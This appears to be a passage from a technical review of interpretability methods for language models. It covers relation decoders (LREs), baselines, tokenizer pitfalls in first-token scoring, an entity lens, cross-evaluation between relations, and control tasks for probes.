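Trained decoders can do worse than always guessing a relation's most common answer. Using GPT-J, Christ and colleagues trained a compact network that produces the decoders for all relations at once, and tested it on subjects left out of the training data. It scored lower than this guess on 13 of the 47 standard relations. On their extended set of 79 relations, it averaged 0.42 compared with 0.30 for the guess, but scored lower on 22 of them.

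A relation can have many different answers and still be easy to guess if one answer is far more common than the rest. Lu and colleagues therefore use the effective number of answers, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the answers in the dataset. Two equally common answers give 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. They controlled for this number because relations that are easy to guess might both look linear and lead models to make up answers about invented people and companies. With it as the only control, the link between linearity and made-up answers stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant.

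Subtracting the default score changes how relations compare with each other and shows when a relation's scores stay close to the default at every layer. It doesn't change which layer scores highest for a given relation, because that relation's default is the same at every layer.

### Tokens that are not the answer

Rohweder and colleagues first measured a faithfulness of 1.000 for two relations, linking presidents to their birth year and their election year. Both scores were wrong because OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every answer was a space. The model and the decoder both returned a space for every president.

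Moving the space to the end of the prompt made the next token part of the year, and faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. The corrected scores still cover only the first three digits, so a decoder that confuses 1743 with 1748 counts as faithful.

A layer sweep would probably not have revealed this error, because a decoder that always returns a space can score 100% at many layers. Printing the tokens that the model and the decoder return for a few subjects reveals it immediately. This check is worth repeating for each new model because tokenizers differ in whether they attach a space to the digits after it.

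Names cause a less obvious version of the problem. Rohweder and colleagues find that in six of the 47 relations, more than 25% of the distinct answers share their first token with another answer. These relations include people's mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%). A decoder can match the first token in these relations without distinguishing between the answers that share it.

First-token scoring can also count correct answers as errors. In the experiments on capitals and largest cities, OLMo's "Sao Paulo" counted as wrong because it begins with a different token from "São Paulo", and "Delhi" counted as wrong because the dataset has "New Delhi". The single letter "N", however, counted as correct for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. For the complete decoders, the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

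Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers, but a decoder that reproduces one final-layer state predicts only one token. An easier precaution is to repeat the scoring using only answers with a unique first token and report how many subjects remain.

### Separating the constant from the subject

An LRE multiplies the subject state by a scaled matrix and adds a constant vector. Decoding the constant vector alone shows how many answers the decoder gets right without using the subject state.

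Rohweder and colleagues swapped subject terms between the decoders for capitals and largest cities at layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B, and did the same for athletes' positions and sports. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Decoder for | Subjects | Complete decoder | Own constant, other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
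| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

For sports, the constant alone gives the correct answer for 6 of the 24 athletes, so at least 16 of the complete decoder's 22 correct answers depend on the subject term.

The swaps also show that a good score doesn't require a subject term fitted to the relation. The position decoder's apparent improvement with the subject term for sports is probably due to chance. When the researchers recomputed the constant from 500 random sets of other athletes, the swapped version averaged 17.3 correct positions and the complete decoder averaged 18.3.

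This test works only for relations that already decode well. The mother and father relations would be a harder case, because they share many subjects and both answers are people's names, but their decoders almost never return the right name, so there are no correct answers for a swap to preserve. The 22 countries were also a favourable selection, because Rohweder and colleagues kept only those for which OLMo answers both questions correctly. This removed countries such as Ecuador and the Philippines, for which OLMo names the capital when asked for the largest city.

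They ran the swaps only at layer 17, but the balance between the two parts should change with depth. In the upper layers, the Jacobian shrinks and the subject term shrinks with it, until only the constant is left. Plotting the constant's score next to the complete decoder's score at every layer would show how much the subject contributes at each depth, and would take no further runs of the model. If the complete decoder scores 0.62 at layer 14 and 0.60 at layer 17, but the constant alone scores 0.40 at layer 14 and 0.10 at layer 17, then layer 17 is the better choice for studying what the subject state contains.

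### A readout that never sees the relation

The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues tests whether a fact is prominent in the subject state before anyone asks for it. It works in four steps:

1. Put the subject in a neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is known for", and save the subject state s.
2. Compute the Jacobians Jᵢ in the same prompt for several reference subjects of the same type, here other people.
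3. Average Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the references and pass the result through the output head.
4. Find the rank of the model's answer to the relation's question, such as "trumpet", in the resulting list of tokens.

Subtracting the reference states sᵢ removes what the subject has in common with other subjects of its type. For Russia, this favours "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe".

A relation's score is the negative median of log₁₀(rank) over its subjects, so higher is better. On OLMo-3-7B, the score is −0.48 for the countries of cities, so the typical answer ranks about third. For universities it is −4.38, or a rank of about 24,000.

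The correlation between these scores and LRE faithfulness rises from 0.74 to 0.78 after accounting for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, gives correlations from 0.70 to 0.80. The number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer correlates with faithfulness at only 0.46.

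This supports the view that high faithfulness usually depends on what the subject state makes prominent, but there were exceptions. Decoders for gender, universities and continents were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than their lens scores predicted, and all three can do well by choosing among a few first tokens. Decoders for fathers, mothers and CEOs were 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted, and nearly every subject in these relations has a different answer.

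Rohweder and colleagues also replaced the LRE's subject term with a version of the lens without the subtraction. The sports decoder was then right for 21 athletes instead of 22, but the capitals decoder dropped from 12 correct answers to 7. When they inserted the readout for a different subject, the capitals decoder was right for no countries and the sports decoder for only 3 of 24 athletes. This is a stricter control than removing the subject term, because the wrong subject still supplies whatever all athletes have in common.

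The version with the subtraction can fail if the reference subjects are poorly chosen. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight reference people were not French and 665 when they were, because the subtraction had then removed the answer. Without the subtraction, the median ranks were 64 and 55, respectively.

The correlations are weaker in the other six models. The last column applies the output head directly to the subject state.

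| Model | Entity lens | Output head alone |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With fewer than 30 relations per model, differences of about 0.1 may be due to chance. Still, the output head alone predicts faithfulness at least as well as the lens in three of the seven models, so the evidence for the general idea is stronger than the evidence for this lens. The choice of layer is also untested, and Rohweder and colleagues note that another layer could affect relations differently.

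The lens is much less informative about individual facts. Within a relation, the lens's rank for an answer correlates only weakly with the LRE's rank (median 0.24, range −0.40 to 0.66). The lens can indicate which relations need a closer look, but not which of a decoder's correct answers came from the subject.

### A relation or a shared property

A decoder that clearly reads the subject may still not represent the relation it is named after. To test this, Christ and colleagues used cross-evaluation, applying each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation and scoring the output against the other relation's answers. For 47 relations, this gives a 47 × 47 grid, with the ordinary scores on the diagonal.

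Most decoders did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another one. The decoders for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits were largely interchangeable, scoring around 0.65. The occupation decoder did better on character traits than the character-trait decoder did. In the extended dataset, relations whose answers are countries also formed a group, although their subjects range from landmarks to languages.

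Christ and colleagues conclude that these decoders mostly extract a broad property of the subject, such as its country, rather than a specific relation. They found the same groups of relations in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, though they had not guessed all the groups correctly. The relations about gender split into one group for roles and one for names, and the relations they had expected to share a property of age had nothing in common.

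Some groups had little to do with meaning. A decoder for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Another group contained theorems named after mathematicians and chips named after their manufacturers. For these, the decoder can copy part of the subject.

Cross-evaluation needs a default baseline too. If two relations have the same two possible answers, a decoder that always returns one of them can score 50% or more on both, so a score of 0.65 is weaker evidence of a shared gender property than it appears. Two relations can also have the same answer for the same subject. The standard dataset has 18 countries in both the capital and the largest-city relation, and the capital is the largest city in nine of them, so a decoder that always returns the capital would be right about the largest city for half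 of these countries.

That is why Rohweder and colleagues restricted their swaps to countries where the two cities differ. Their results fit the idea of shared properties. They also show that the decoders for capitals and largest cities largely share the subject term, and that the constant determines which city the decoder returns. Cross-evaluation can't reveal this because it moves the whole decoder at once.

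### Why two averages for GPT-J differ

Christ and colleagues also fitted ordinary LREs to GPT-J for comparison with their trained decoders. These LREs had an average faithfulness of 0.41, while Hernandez and colleagues had measured 0.59 with the same model and dataset. The gap may not be due to a worse choice of layer, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

| | Hernandez and colleagues | Christ and colleagues |
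|---|---|---|
| Average faithfulness | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer | The model's top token | The dataset's answer |
| Pairs scored | Only those GPT-J answers correctly | No such filter described |
| Scale factor β | 2.25 | None in the formula |
| Subject layer | Chosen for each relation by causality | Not stated |
| Examples per decoder | 8 | 8 |

The scale factor alone could explain most of the gap. Hernandez and colleagues' own average was only 0.43 without it (β = 1).

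The choice of pairs could also explain it. GPT-J answers about half of the dataset's pairs correctly. A decoder that approximates GPT-J will usually miss the true answer when GPT-J does, which lowers the decoder's score unless the evaluation excludes those pairs. If GPT-J were right for 70% of a typical relation's subjects and the decoder matched it on 59% of those, the score against the dataset would be 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.41.

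If both differences applied in full, the average would probably have fallen well below 0.41, so some other setting may have raised it. The two averages therefore don't show the effect of the layer. Measuring it would require fitting LREs at both sets of layers with the same β, the same pairs and the same definition of a correct answer.

### Control tasks for trained probes

A probe can learn a task from its labels even if the model does not represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by also training the probe on a control task with random labels. In their main example, the real task is to identify a word's part of speech. For the control task, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising the word and memorising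 its label.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

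The control also changed which layer looked best. The table gives the linear probe's results on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained network.

| States from | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The part-of-speech probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer but clearly more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech.

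Researchers have to run the control at every layer they compare because accuracy on the control changes with depth. If Hewitt and Liang had run it only on the first layer and subtracted 71.2 from both scores, the second layer would have had a selectivity of 25.4, and the first layer would still have looked better. The control does not always reverse the order of the layers. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe had nearly the same selectivity on both layers (6.7 and 6.2).

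Relation decoders need a modified control because a relation's test subjects do not appear among its training subjects, whereas words recur in both the training and test text. If each musician received a random instrument, no probe could predict it for new musicians, and the control would stay at chance at every layer. A more useful version assigns the random instrument to the last token of the name, so that everyone called Davis gets "violin". If a probe does well on this control at layer 2, it can recognise surnames there, and a native-language probe at that layer might also be guessing from surnames.

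Two recent studies also base their random labels on information a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, separately for each task and layer. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the second control, so they used more than position. A researcher could create a similar control for a relation decoder by shuffling native languages among people born in the same country.

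*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes for each task, model architecture and layer. Their accuracy differed between tasks but showed no pattern across layers. On one task with two answers, it stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. When control accuracy shows no pattern across layers, it cannot explain differences between layers in the real probes' accuracy, but a researcher has to run the control at every layer to find this out.

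A high score on random labels is supposed to show that the probe memorises, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the hidden states contribute nothing to that score. Its probe reached 74.5% on random parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective method tested, while the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Random labels that depend on the word are easier to learn from states that identify the word clearly, so a high control score may reflect the states as much as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a doubtful way to rank different kinds of probe. This problem matters less when the same kind of probe reads several layers, because the researcher needs to know how easily it can recognise the name at each layer.
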